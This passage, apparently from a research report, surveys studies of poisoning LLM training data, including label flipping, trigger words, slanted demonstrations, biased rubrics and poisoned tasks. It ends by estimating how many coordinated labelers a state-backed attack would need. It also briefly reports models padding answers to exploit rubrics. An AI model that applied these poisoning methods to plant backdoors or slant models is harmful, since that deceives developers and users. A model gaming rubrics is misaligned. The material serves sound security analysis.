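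The 0.3% result comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. They tried to raise or lower the score of one particular answer, using a LLaMA-7B reward model trained on 30,000 pairs from a public safety dataset. They chose the hardest targets, raising the lowest-scoring answer and lowering the highest-scoring one. One version of the attack raises an answer by flipping the pairs whose losing answer most resembles it.

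Changing 0.3% of the labels, about 90 in all, gave a 100% success rate in both directions. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed. A further test used poisoned reward models to train a language model with reinforcement learning. Before the attack, the language model chose a randomly picked target answer less than 1% of the time. It chose that answer 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, and 99% with 5% flipped.

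The 0.3% figure comes from a single run. Wu and colleagues ran their other experiments five times, but the language-model experiment needed too much computing power to repeat. The dataset also contained many identical answers, so copies of the target could appear in many pairs, and the 90 flips may have been a large share of all the labels that concerned it. The attack was less efficient on other kinds of data. With Amazon product reviews, complete success required flipping 5% of the labels. In simulated robot tasks, flipping 10% to promote a target succeeded between about half and nine-tenths of the time.

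In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that much more poisoning was needed for the much broader goal of making a model harmful across many subjects, including privacy and violent crime. They trained three open models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, on 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Their best-known result, that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough, depends on adding a trigger to the prompts, so a labeler who only chooses answers couldn't reproduce it.

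For attacks that changed only labels, Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model on clean data, then flipped the pairs with the highest DPO scores, where the model most strongly favored the correct answer. Flipping 25% of the data this way had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. When half the labels are randomly wrong, the right and wrong labels cancel out on average, so the training should teach the model almost nothing about harm. Flipping a selected quarter was therefore enough to undo most of the safety training, but this required more than 10,000 flips, which they call impractical in the real world.

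A flipped label mainly affects similar items, so making a model harmful on every subject takes far more flips than promoting one answer. A government that wanted to change a model's position on one border dispute would also have a narrow goal, but the model would have to express the new position in its own words, in reply to questions that never appeared in the training data.

A model that learns to favor an attacker's answer in training may not give that answer on new prompts. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a DPO experiment in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned and the attack involved more than flipping labels. The models learned to favor the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. One possible reason is that DPO trains a model to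 prefer one answer over another without directly making it likely to write the preferred one.

### Finding the smallest set of flips

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, worked out how few label flips an attacker needs to produce a desired reward model. The attacker can't change prompts or answers but knows the whole dataset and already has a list of flips that would work. The researchers looked for a shorter list that would have the same effect.

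Different sets of labels can train the same reward model. Suppose a model has one feature, and in three pairs the honestly chosen answer scores higher on that feature by 1, 1 and 2 units. Flipping the first two labels changes the total push on the feature's weight by 2 units, and so does flipping only the third. Either way, the trained model gives the feature no weight.

For a real dataset with $N$ pairs and $n$ features, the matrix $\Phi$ has one column per pair, holding the difference between the two answers' features. The list $\theta_O$ gives the original probability that a labeler prefers the first answer in each pair, and $\theta_A$ gives the probabilities under the attacker's plan. The best change $\zeta$ solves

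$$\min_{\zeta}\ \|\zeta\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi(\theta_A-\theta_O), \qquad -\theta_O \le \zeta \le 1-\theta_O.$$

The quantity $\|\zeta\|_1$ is the total size of the changes, which corresponds to the number of flips. The equation requires the new plan to push the weights exactly as the original plan did, and the inequalities keep every probability between 0 and 1. This is a convex program, which standard software can solve reliably. Its solution can include fractions of a flip, so the attacker must round it to whole labels, which can weaken the attack. Yang and colleagues report that when only whole flips are allowed, deciding whether any set of them can reach a given target is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method that works in every case.

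Kusaka and colleagues also proved limits on the minimum cost. Let $\Delta = \theta_A - \theta_O$ be the original plan. Let $P\Delta$ be the part of it that affects the reward model, where $P=\Phi^{\dagger}\Phi$ and $\Phi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\Phi$. Then

$$\frac{\|P\Delta\|_2^2}{\|P\Delta\|_\infty} \;\le\; \text{minimum cost} \;\le\; \min\left\{\left\|\frac{\alpha^*\Delta+\bar{\alpha}P\Delta}{\alpha^*+\bar{\alpha}}\right\|_1,\ \|\Delta\|_1\right\}.$$

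On the left, $\|P\Delta\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $P\Delta$, and $\|P\Delta\|_\infty$ is its largest entry, ignoring signs. On the right, $\alpha^*$ measures how far the probabilities $\theta_O+P\Delta$ fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and $\bar{\alpha}$ measures how much room the attacker's own probabilities leave inside it. If none fall outside, $\|P\Delta\|_1$ is an upper limit. In the three-pair example, the lower limit is 1 and the upper limit is 4/3. The true minimum is 1 flip, compared with 2 in the original plan.

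How much of the original plan the attacker can drop depends mainly on the number of pairs per feature. When pairs greatly outnumber features, much of the plan is redundant. A reward model with more features is therefore harder to attack, provided that its features stay fixed during training.

In practice, training often changes the features too. The same labels can then lead to different models, and the attacker can't be sure which one will result. For this case, Kusaka and colleagues derive a worst-case minimum number of wrong labels, which can be very small. They describe it as conservative, because a real attack with so few wrong labels would probably miss its target.

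Yang and colleagues give a simpler lower limit on the number of flips needed for DPO in log-linear models. If a model already behaved as the attacker wanted, further training on honest labels would push it away from that behavior. Let $\|g^\dagger\|_2$ be the strength of this push. Each flip can counter at most $2\beta$ of the push, so the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|_2/(2\beta)$ flips. This is consistent with the large number of flips needed to make a model harmful on every subject, since so many honest labels push the other way.

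Labelers can flip only the comparisons they receive, and these may include too few pairs that differ in the way the labelers need. If there are none, no combination of flips will reach the target. This matters for political steering because, in the popular datasets that Bhatia and colleagues examined, the two answers in a pair usually took roughly the same position.

To test this in practice, Kusaka and colleagues took a RankPoison plan that flipped 5% of the labels, reduced the number of flips, and trained three models with DPO. The last column of the table shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on clean labels.

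| Dataset and number of pairs | Model | Flips saved | Increase in length: full plan → shortened plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% → 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 | Llama 2 7B | 10.6% | 29% → 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 | Llama 2 13B | 8.2% | 25% → 37% |
| HH-RLHF, 160,800 | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% → 27% |
| HH-RLHF, 160,800 | Llama 2 7B | 29.8% | 108% → 87% |
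| HH-RLHF, 160,800 | Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 163% → 127% |

The savings were larger on the larger dataset, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 pairs, the method saved nothing because the models' features outnumbered the training pairs. In tests on artificial data, savings began once pairs outnumbered features by about five to one.

On HH-RLHF, the attack's effect shrank along with the number of flips, so some of the reduction in flips may just reflect a smaller attack. For Llama 2 13B, both fell by about a fifth. For Phi-3.5-mini, the effect halved with 30% fewer flips. The PKU-SafeRLHF results are better evidence for the method, since the effect stayed about the same or grew with 8% to 13% fewer flips.

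Even the largest reduction only takes the attack from 5% of the labels to about 3.5%, or from roughly 8,000 flipped labels to 5,600. Choosing a narrower goal could reduce the number far more. The calculation also requires the whole dataset, so it would be more useful to a hacker or a dishonest labeling company than to a group of labelers.

### Flipping labels on one topic

Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, tested an attack similar to a secret instruction about one topic. They simulated a hostile version of a training platform, which is software that trains a model on a developer's preference data. In their scenario the labelers are honest, but the platform flips some of their labels before training. A labeling company could do the same before delivering the data.

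The developer in the experiment wants a model that produces less hate speech. The platform uses a small language model to find the pairs that involve hate speech, and it leaves the others alone. The language model selected a quarter of the 6,192 pairs, which came from HH-RLHF. The researchers flipped 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the selected pairs and trained two small reward models.

Flipping every hate-speech label lowered the accuracy of the reward model based on DistilBERT from 65.7% to 59.1%, and that of the one based on GPT-2 from 66.7% to 63.4%. Both models tended to give higher scores to a separate collection of texts that included hate speech. Flipping only a quarter of the hate-speech labels, about 390 pairs, lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for DistilBERT and 1.0 point for GPT-2.

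They then used the reward models to train three versions of GPT-2. The clean reward model mostly scored the poisoned versions' answers lower, and the difference was visible even when a quarter of the hate-speech labels were flipped. But the pattern varied between models, and the study had no human judges or comparison with random flips.

This experiment suggests that flipped labels on one topic can affect a model's behavior on that topic, but it provides little evidence about how many a real attack would need. The largest language model had 762 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. Hate speech also made up a quarter of the data, whereas a territorial dispute might account for one prompt in a thousand.

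### Filtering out the flips

A flipped label often contradicts what the model has learned from the other labels, so it should produce a high loss. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss. The share of prompts that received longer answers fell from 73.1% to 65.3%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The filter probably removed some honest labels that the model needed to learn about harm.

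RankPoison is also designed to make its flips hard to find. It selects pairs whose answers have similar scores, so the model considers the flipped label almost as probable as the original. Honest labelers also disagree most often about such pairs.

Wu and colleagues tested three defenses against their language-model attack. One removes high-loss pairs, another looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal representation of the data, and the third, ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it statistically. None significantly weakened the best attacks, even though only 0.3% of the labels were wrong. ALIBI did better on product reviews. When 10% of the labels were flipped, it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for raising a product and 40% for lowering one.

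Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that standard methods missed most of the poisoned pairs. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss failed, while removing the 10% with the *lowest* loss caught 60% of the pairs their main method selected for poisoning. The low-loss filter did poorly against randomly chosen pairs, so to rely on it, a developer would have to know how the attacker chose them. At least some of these tests used poisoned prompts with triggers, so they aren't all direct evidence about label flips.

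A newer defense doesn't try to find the flips. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove the pairs where a flip *could* do the most damage, whether or not anyone has flipped them. The developer guesses the largest number of flips an attacker could make, $K$, and drops the $K$ pairs whose answers differ most in their features. If $s_{K+1}$ is the largest possible effect of a flip among the remaining pairs, the surviving flips can shift the average push in training by at most

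$$\frac{K\,s_{K+1}}{N-K}.$$

Dropping the pairs with the largest differences also discards their honest labels, which may be among the most informative. A softer version gives those pairs less weight. Dropping pairs helps most when the attacker has concentrated on them rather than spreading the flips across ordinary pairs. The guarantees apply to log-linear models, and the tests on more complex models were preliminary and small.

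### From experiments to working labelers

The largest model in these label-flipping studies had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026 probably have. The 2026 studies by Yang and colleagues improve the theory but don't test large models. No published experiment shows labelers changing a leading model only by choosing the wrong answers.

A larger model isn't necessarily safer from poisoning. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested preference poisoning on models that handle both images and text, by altering the images slightly instead of changing the labels. Qwen3-VL-2B was easier to attack on one task, while the larger Qwen3-VL-8B was easier to attack on another. Because the attack was different and the range of model sizes was small, these results don't predict how a leading model would respond to flipped labels.

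The training method may matter more than size. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF is harder to attack efficiently than DPO because it uses a separate reward model. Choosing pairs by the gap in their scores had helped greatly in their DPO experiments with triggers, but not in Rando and Tramèr's earlier RLHF experiments. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that triggers worked better when the developer trained for longer or used a smaller $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its starting point.

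Working labelers know much less than most of the simulated attackers. They see only the pairs assigned to them, and they usually don't know which model the developer will train. Wu and colleagues tested attackers who saw only part of the data, and their success fell fairly slowly as they saw less. But those tests used simulated robots and video games, not language models.

Knowing the model helps an attacker choose the most influential pairs to flip. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the top 0.5% of pairs for each of their models and found that Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% in common, while Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. The best pairs to flip for one model could therefore be a poor choice for another.

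Labelers don't need the whole dataset to follow a simple rule, such as preferring longer answers or choosing whichever answer favors a government's position. They would waste more flipped labels than an attacker with a computer and all the data, but their flips would still push in the same direction. Their influence would be limited mainly by how many relevant pairs they received and how many honest labels opposed them. The older public datasets also give little idea of how an attack would fare when several people judge every pair, as they did for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3.

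Replacing most human labelers with AI wouldn't necessarily remove this route. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters learns from preference labels and then labels data for a 7-billion-parameter model. As the poisoned share of the smaller model's training data rose from 5% to 20%, the larger model became steadily more harmful, even though it never trained on the poisoned labels directly. If a developer trains an AI labeler on human judgments, each flipped label could influence many of the labels the AI produces.

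## What labelers can do by writing prompts, answers or rubrics

Labelers who only choose between answers can't steer a model on a subject unless the answers differ on it. Those who write prompts, answers or grading criteria can supply the missing material themselves. They can also plant a trigger, or link a name to claims the model would never have made by chance.

### What writing adds to a label

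In the simplified reward model that scores accuracy and support for a government's policy, a flipped label pushed the support weight up with a force of 0.7 and the accuracy weight down with the same force. Suppose a labeler instead writes both answers, making them equally accurate but one three units more supportive. The model scores the two answers the same and gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Choosing the supportive one then pushes the support weight up with a force of 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, which is more than twice the force from the flipped label, and leaves the accuracy weight unchanged. The written pair is also harder to object to, because its answers are equally accurate.

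A trigger also has the advantage that honest labels don't counteract it. They weaken a slant whenever they cover the same subject, but an invented trigger word appears only in the prompts of the people who planted it.

### Prompts with a secret word

Rando and Tramèr tested their secret word for unlocking harmful answers on about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic's public data, in which labelers had marked the less harmful of two answers. They poisoned some of these by adding the word to the prompt and swapping the label. They then trained reward models based on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

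The reward models were easy to corrupt. With 0.5% of the data poisoned (212 comparisons), the smaller model scored the safer answer higher only 42.5% of the time when the trigger word was present, down from 73.3%. Without the word, its accuracy was 74.5%, slightly better than the clean model's. Poisoning 5% of the data cut accuracy with the word to 28.2%, and poisoning 10% made little further difference. Six other triggers, one of them a single character, worked about as well.

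Changing the finished model took about ten times as much poisoned data. After reinforcement learning, the language models stayed safe until about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. From that point the trigger word brought out harmful answers even on subjects the poisoned prompts hadn't covered, while the models still behaved safely without it. A share of 3% was enough when all the poisoned prompts were about murder. The effect then seldom spread to other kinds of harm, but a government interested in only one subject wouldn't need it to. A share of 3% also worked, though less strongly, when the reinforcement learning stage went through the prompts twice.

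The gap probably exists because a reward model can only reward answers that the language model writes. A language model with some safety training seldom writes harmful answers, so the corrupted reward model often has none to reward. More poisoned prompts give the language model more chances to produce one. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates bad labels because honest labelers already disagree so much.

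The experiment favors the attacker by assuming that the developer reuses the labelers' prompts in the final reinforcement learning stage and that nobody checks the labels. With new prompts, the secret word would never come up in that stage. But the simulated attacker had to use old conversations and couldn't tailor prompts to the model, as a real labeler might. A developer also can't simply delete harmful prompts, since safety training depends on them.

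### False facts from prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by an ordinary chatbot user, who can write prompts and rate the replies but can't write the replies. Labelers who chat with a model and judge what it says, as Meta's did for Llama 2, have at least this much control. To get the model to write the text that will later corrupt it, the attacker asks it to pick at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker then approves only the false one. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models tested, wrote the false statement 47% of the time.

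The main experiments trained Zephyr 7B on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. They used KTO, a training method that learns from approvals and disapprovals of individual answers instead of comparisons between answers. On multiple-choice questions, the share of answers endorsing a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to 65%, and the share endorsing fake financial news rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

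The effect mostly vanished when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, false claims appeared in 16% of answers. The effect was also much weaker under DPO, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable.

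The exception was code, where a model given the usual 200 poisoned ratings left out a standard security check in 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a tendency the model already has is easier than overwriting a fact it has learned. A state using this method would therefore be more likely to succeed in weakening the code a model writes than in changing what the model says about history.

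The same study has the clearest measure of how much influence labelers gain by also writing the answers. When the researchers attached false answers to the questions, again in 10% of 2,000 examples, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of its open-ended replies. The same number of prompts and votes without written answers had no such effect on open-ended claims about the animal or the news.

### Answers that praise or attack a name

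The attack in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is closer to what a government might want, because it changes opinions and needs no trigger. Its six targets were Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. For each one, Google's PaLM 2 wrote answers that closely resembled the originals but mentioned the target favorably or unfavorably.

The researchers added 2,000 poisoned pairs of answers to 44,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6% of the original dataset), and 3,500 to 349,000 pairs from Reddit (1%). Many of the poisoned pairs ranked a planted answer above an ordinary rejected one. Others trained the reward model to distinguish answers by sentiment, for instance by ranking praise of Shell above criticism of it.

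After training, the reward models scored the planted answers higher than the answers people originally chose in 88% of comparisons on Anthropic's data and 90% on Reddit's. Clean reward models did so in 22% and 65%. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons didn't change, so a routine test would have found nothing wrong.

A language model with 11 billion parameters then went through three rounds of a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each round it wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model trained on those answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if mentions with the intended sentiment kept rising and reached at least 10% of the top-scoring answers. Eighteen of 24 attacks met that standard. Praise was much easier to introduce than criticism. Ten of the 12 attempts at praise reached 95% or more, while five of the attempts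 at criticism never got above 3%.

Those figures overstate the attack's strength and usefulness. They describe the best of 32 answers as judged by a corrupted reward model, which isn't what an ordinary user would see. A model that mentioned Coca-Cola in nearly every reply would also be caught quickly. The researchers think more targeted data could limit the mentions to relevant prompts, but they didn't test this.

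The attack also depended on corrupting both the demonstrations and the preference data. When a clean reward model ranked the poisoned language model's early answers, it picked few that mentioned the target. A developer that buys demonstrations from one supplier and preference labels from another may be partly protected, provided the same government can't influence both suppliers. This evidence comes only from re-ranking existing answers; no new model was trained on the results.

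### How vulnerability varies between models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran one attack on 21 open models to see which were most vulnerable. They rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of a dataset to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration, and added a short, ordinary question to the end of those prompts as a trigger. They then trained the models with DPO. The score is how many percentage points more often a poisoned model mentioned the target than a clean one did when the trigger was present, averaged over the four targets.

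| Model family | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 8 (0.5B) | 78 (14B) |
| Qwen-1.5 | 37 (4B) | 82 (14B) |
| OLMo | 10 (1B) | 15 (7B) |
| Gemma-2 | 11 (2B) | 9 (9B) |
| Yi-1.5 | 2 (6B) | 1 (9B) |
| Llama 2 | 67 (7B) | 12 (13B) |

Larger size evidently doesn't protect a model, though it doesn't reliably make it more vulnerable either. Results also varied widely within a single model. Llama 2 7B gained 96 points for Trump and only 4 for Tesla. An attacker who succeeded with one name could fail with another, and would have trouble predicting which names would work.

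To study the effect of the poisoned share, Fu and colleagues varied it from 0.01% to 5%. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, they fitted the formula

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where $f$ is how often the model mentions Tesla and $r$ is the poisoned share. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model's behavior substantially. Their own formula suggests otherwise. It puts mentions at 0.25% when 1% of the data is poisoned, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%, so a small effort achieves almost nothing and most of the gain comes at the end. The formula is only a rough guide, though. The version for Qwen-1.5-14B predicts mentions in 6.5% of answers at a 3% share, while the main experiment found about 65%.

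The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. Llama 3 8B gained 6 points for Tesla with the ordinary question and 7 with the word "please", but 85 to 97 with words or phrases that looked out of place in the prompt. An attacker may therefore have to accept a weaker effect in order to use a trigger that is hard to notice.

Triggers can also work with wording that wasn't in the poisoned data. In one test, the poisoned prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025, and the clean ones gave it as 2022 or 2023. The models became less helpful when the year was given as 2026 or 2027 too, but behaved normally when it was given as 2020 or 2021.

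Fu and colleagues also tried to lower the quality of answers by adding the trigger to 5% of another dataset and swapping the labels. Helpfulness fell by 21% to 58%, depending on the model, while honesty never fell by more than 12%. It appears to be easier to make a model unhelpful when the trigger is present than to make it dishonest.

### Demonstrations and the near-constant number

An attacker who poisons a demonstration controls the prompt and every word of the answer. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other organizations tested poisoned demonstrations in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They note that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply demonstrations. Their best-known result is about pretraining, which mostly uses text from the web rather than from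 labelers. They found that 250 planted documents could make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger.

In the main test, each poisoned demonstration combined a harmful question, a trigger and an answer that complied. The researchers added an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger, followed by refusals, and mixed all of these with harmless demonstrations. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on datasets of different sizes. The number of poisoned demonstrations decided whether the attack worked, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made almost no difference. They summarized the results with the formula

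$$S = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}},$$

where $S$ is the attack's success rate, $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ is the number of poisoned demonstrations. For an 80% success rate, the formula gives about 30 poisoned demonstrations in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Expressed as a share, the same attack needs 3% of the first dataset and 0.03% of the second. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit their data about as well.

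They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public service to switch into German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The developer's settings affected this number more than the amount of clean data did. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

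Later training can undo the poisoning. When all the poisoned demonstrations came first, training Llama on about 100,000 harmless ones afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples of answering in English greatly weakened the switch into German, but these examples directly targeted the behavior the attacker had planted. Ordinary safety training would often correct obedience to harmful requests in the same way, but it might contain nothing about a minor territorial dispute. The study didn't test whether its planted behavior survives a full round of RLHF.

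### Why some studies count examples and others percentages

Rando and Tramèr concluded that the poisoned share matters more than the number of poisoned prompts, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. The difference is important for large datasets. If a developer has a million comparisons, an attacker would need to control 50,000 of them if changing the finished model takes 5%, but about 2,100 might be enough if it takes a fixed number.

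The findings conflict partly because researchers set up their experiments differently. Only some of them varied the amount of clean data while keeping the poisoned data fixed, which is necessary to tell whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data.

| Study | Type of training | Poisoned data in a successful attack | Varied the clean data separately? |
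|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | About 2,100 comparisons (5%) | No |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 2,000 pairs (4.6%) or 3,500 (1%) | No, but used two datasets |
| Fu and colleagues | DPO | 3% of pairs, for the more vulnerable models | No |
| Hillel and colleagues | KTO | 100 ratings among 10,000 clean ones | Yes |
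| Souly and colleagues | Demonstrations | Dozens of examples | Yes |

The studies that did vary the amount of clean data found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage. Rando and Tramèr based their conclusion on finding that training twice on data with 3% poisoning worked less well than training once on data with 5%. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because seeing the same prompts again isn't the same as seeing new ones. The results in Best-of-Venom fit a fixed number somewhat better than a fixed percentage. Its Reddit dataset was eight times as large as its other dataset, but less than twice as many poisoned pairs gave broadly similar results.

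Whether the share or the number of poisoned labels matters also depends on whether honest data contradicts them. Suppose $k$ poisoned labels favor answer A over answer B, and $m$ honest labels favor B over A. The Bradley–Terry score gap settles at $\ln(k/m)$, so the share matters, and doubling the honest labels cancels the effect of doubling the poisoned ones. With an invented trigger, $m$ is zero, so extra clean data doesn't counteract the attack and the number of poisoned labels matters instead. Hillel and colleagues explain their result on financial news in a similar way, saying that each poisoned rating pushed toward the same false claim while most of the clean ratings concerned something else.

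How easily an attacker can corrupt a model also depends on the stage of training. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a similar harmful behavior in several ways. About 50 poisoned demonstrations worked as well as 200 poisoned tasks in reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. RLHF was the hardest to corrupt, because the attacker had to poison both the reward model and the prompts, and the resulting signal was often too weak to change the language model.

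The number of poisoned examples is therefore a better guide than their share of the data to whether labelers can teach a model a triggered behavior through demonstrations. Their share of similar items matters more when labelers try to slant a model's answers on a subject that honest labelers also write about. These studies don't settle which measure is better for RLHF with a trigger, because none of them held the poisoned comparisons fixed while adding clean ones through the whole RLHF process.

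### Corrupted rubrics

A rubric can influence a model without containing any false statements. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, tested this with rubrics that an AI judge uses to compare two answers. Their attacker can edit the rubric but not the judge, the prompts or the answers. Developers usually check a new rubric by comparing the judge's choices with human choices on a set of test questions, so the attacker's rubric also has to pass that check.

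The researchers had a language model revise the rubric over several rounds, using lists of the judge's supposed mistakes. The lists included real mistakes on the test questions, but for a separate set of target questions they presented the judge's *correct* choices as mistakes. The researchers kept only revised rubrics that did at least as well as the original on held-out test questions, then picked the one that made the judge perform worst on the target questions. Its edits read like ordinary refinements.

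The judge's accuracy on the target questions fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. The researchers then trained models with DPO, using the judge's choices as preference labels, and the bias carried over to those models. Giving the judge worked examples, combining several judges, and checking the rubric on more than one set of test questions all reduced the problem but didn't remove it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* points out that replacing the rubric later doesn't repair a model already trained on the biased labels.

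This is the best evidence that someone who controls a project's guidance could steer a model while passing the developer's checks. It is a limited guide to what a state could do, because the attack needed sample questions from the target and many trials with the judge, which an ordinary labeler wouldn't have. The targets were also broad, such as safety questions in general, rather than a single political dispute.

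Expert labelers more often write a separate rubric for each task, and none of these studies corrupted rubrics of that kind. The arithmetic of training suggests that a small change could matter. GRPO, the method that scores several of a model's answers against each other, converts each answer's score $R_i$ into a training signal

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a task, and all of them score the same on the honest criteria. Four also satisfy a slanted criterion worth one point out of 100. The mean is half a point above the lower score and the standard deviation is half a point, so the four slanted answers get a signal of +1 and the others get −1. The signal would be the same if the criterion were worth 50 points. The slanted criterion has much less effect when the answers also differ on the honest criteria. If their scores on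 those criteria typically differ by ten points, the extra point shifts the signal by only about 0.1.

The rubric would then apply this pressure repeatedly. Guo and colleagues had the model write eight answers to each task on each of five passes through the data, so one task's rubric would score 40 answers. A labeling company that sold the task to several developers would spread the same criterion to several models. A criterion that rewards a country's official place names, for example, could easily pass for ordinary concern about accuracy.

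Models learn to exploit even rubrics that nobody has tampered with. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that pad their answers with filler to satisfy criteria about completeness. A model would learn to satisfy a slanted criterion in the same way, but the resulting behavior would be what the criterion's writer intended.

### Corrupted tasks and environments

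An attacker can also corrupt the task and leave the grading alone. Guo and colleagues did this with mathematics, science and programming problems whose answers a program can check. They combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request in each poisoned task, so that a model that refused the request also failed the problem. The checker worked as intended, grading only the solution to the ordinary problem, but this rewarded models for complying with the harmful request.

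The researchers added 200 of these tasks to datasets of 8,000 to 13,000 tasks and trained five models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models gave harmful answers to 9% to 25% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. After training, they did so for 60% to 76%. They performed about as well on ordinary problems as models trained on clean data, and were about as safe when the trigger was absent. As with demonstrations, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned tasks and hardly at all on the size of the dataset.

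Attacks through tasks needed more poisoned examples than attacks through demonstrations, but the behavior they taught spread further. With 200 poisoned examples each, the attack through tasks succeeded on 82% of unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, compared with 39% for demonstrations. Rando and Tramèr had similarly found that a model trained only on poisoned demonstrations didn't extend the behavior to new subjects, while one that also went through reinforcement learning did. The poisoned demonstrations also made the model less safe without the trigger, which would give a developer a better chance of noticing the attack.

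A labeler would struggle to copy this attack. The trigger is a long set of instructions, which is far more conspicuous than a single word. The researchers also ran their candidate tasks on several other models and kept only those that had produced both a harmful answer and a correct solution. Without that screening, the attack's success rate on one standard test fell from 59% to 9%. The method has so far worked only for making models obey harmful requests, not for changing opinions.

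Simulated workplaces may give labelers more ways to influence a model, because the model reads all the emails, files, web pages and tool outputs in them. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers an attacker who wants an AI agent to behave maliciously whenever it reads a harmless-looking trigger. The paper lists outside vendors and human annotators among the sources of the recorded sessions that developers use to train such agents. Whoever builds a simulated workplace often also writes the verifier, and so controls both what the model sees and what counts as success. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the attacker controlled only the tasks.

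## How many coordinated labelers it would take

Poisoning experiments measure an attack by how much data it corrupts, either as a share of the dataset or as a number of examples. Judging whether a government could carry out such an attack through labelers requires converting those amounts into a number of people. That number ranges from one to several hundred, and it depends more on how a labeling company divides up the work than on the size of the dataset.

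### From corrupted labels to people

If $N$ items each receive $r$ labels and each labeler judges $q$ items, the workforce is $Nr/q$ people. If a share $s$ of the labelers coordinate, the number of coordinated labelers is $sNr/q$. The table gives the values for a simple case.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, $N$ | 1,000,000 | Assumption, somewhat below the total for Meta's Llama 2 |
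| Labels per comparison, $r$ | 1 | Assumption, true of Anthropic's public data |
| Comparisons per labeler, $q$ | 1,000 | Assumption, about four weeks of full-time work at ten minutes each |
| Coordinated share, $s$ | Calculated | Depends on the goal |

These values imply a workforce of 1,000. Corrupting 0.5% of the data, which was enough to corrupt Rando and Tramèr's reward model, would take 5,000 flipped labels. Five labelers could do this by flipping every label, or 50 by flipping one in ten. Changing their finished model took 5% corruption, which would require 50 labelers flipping every label or 500 flipping one in ten. Labelers who flip only one in ten would be harder to spot, because honest labelers already go against the generally favored answer about one time in six.

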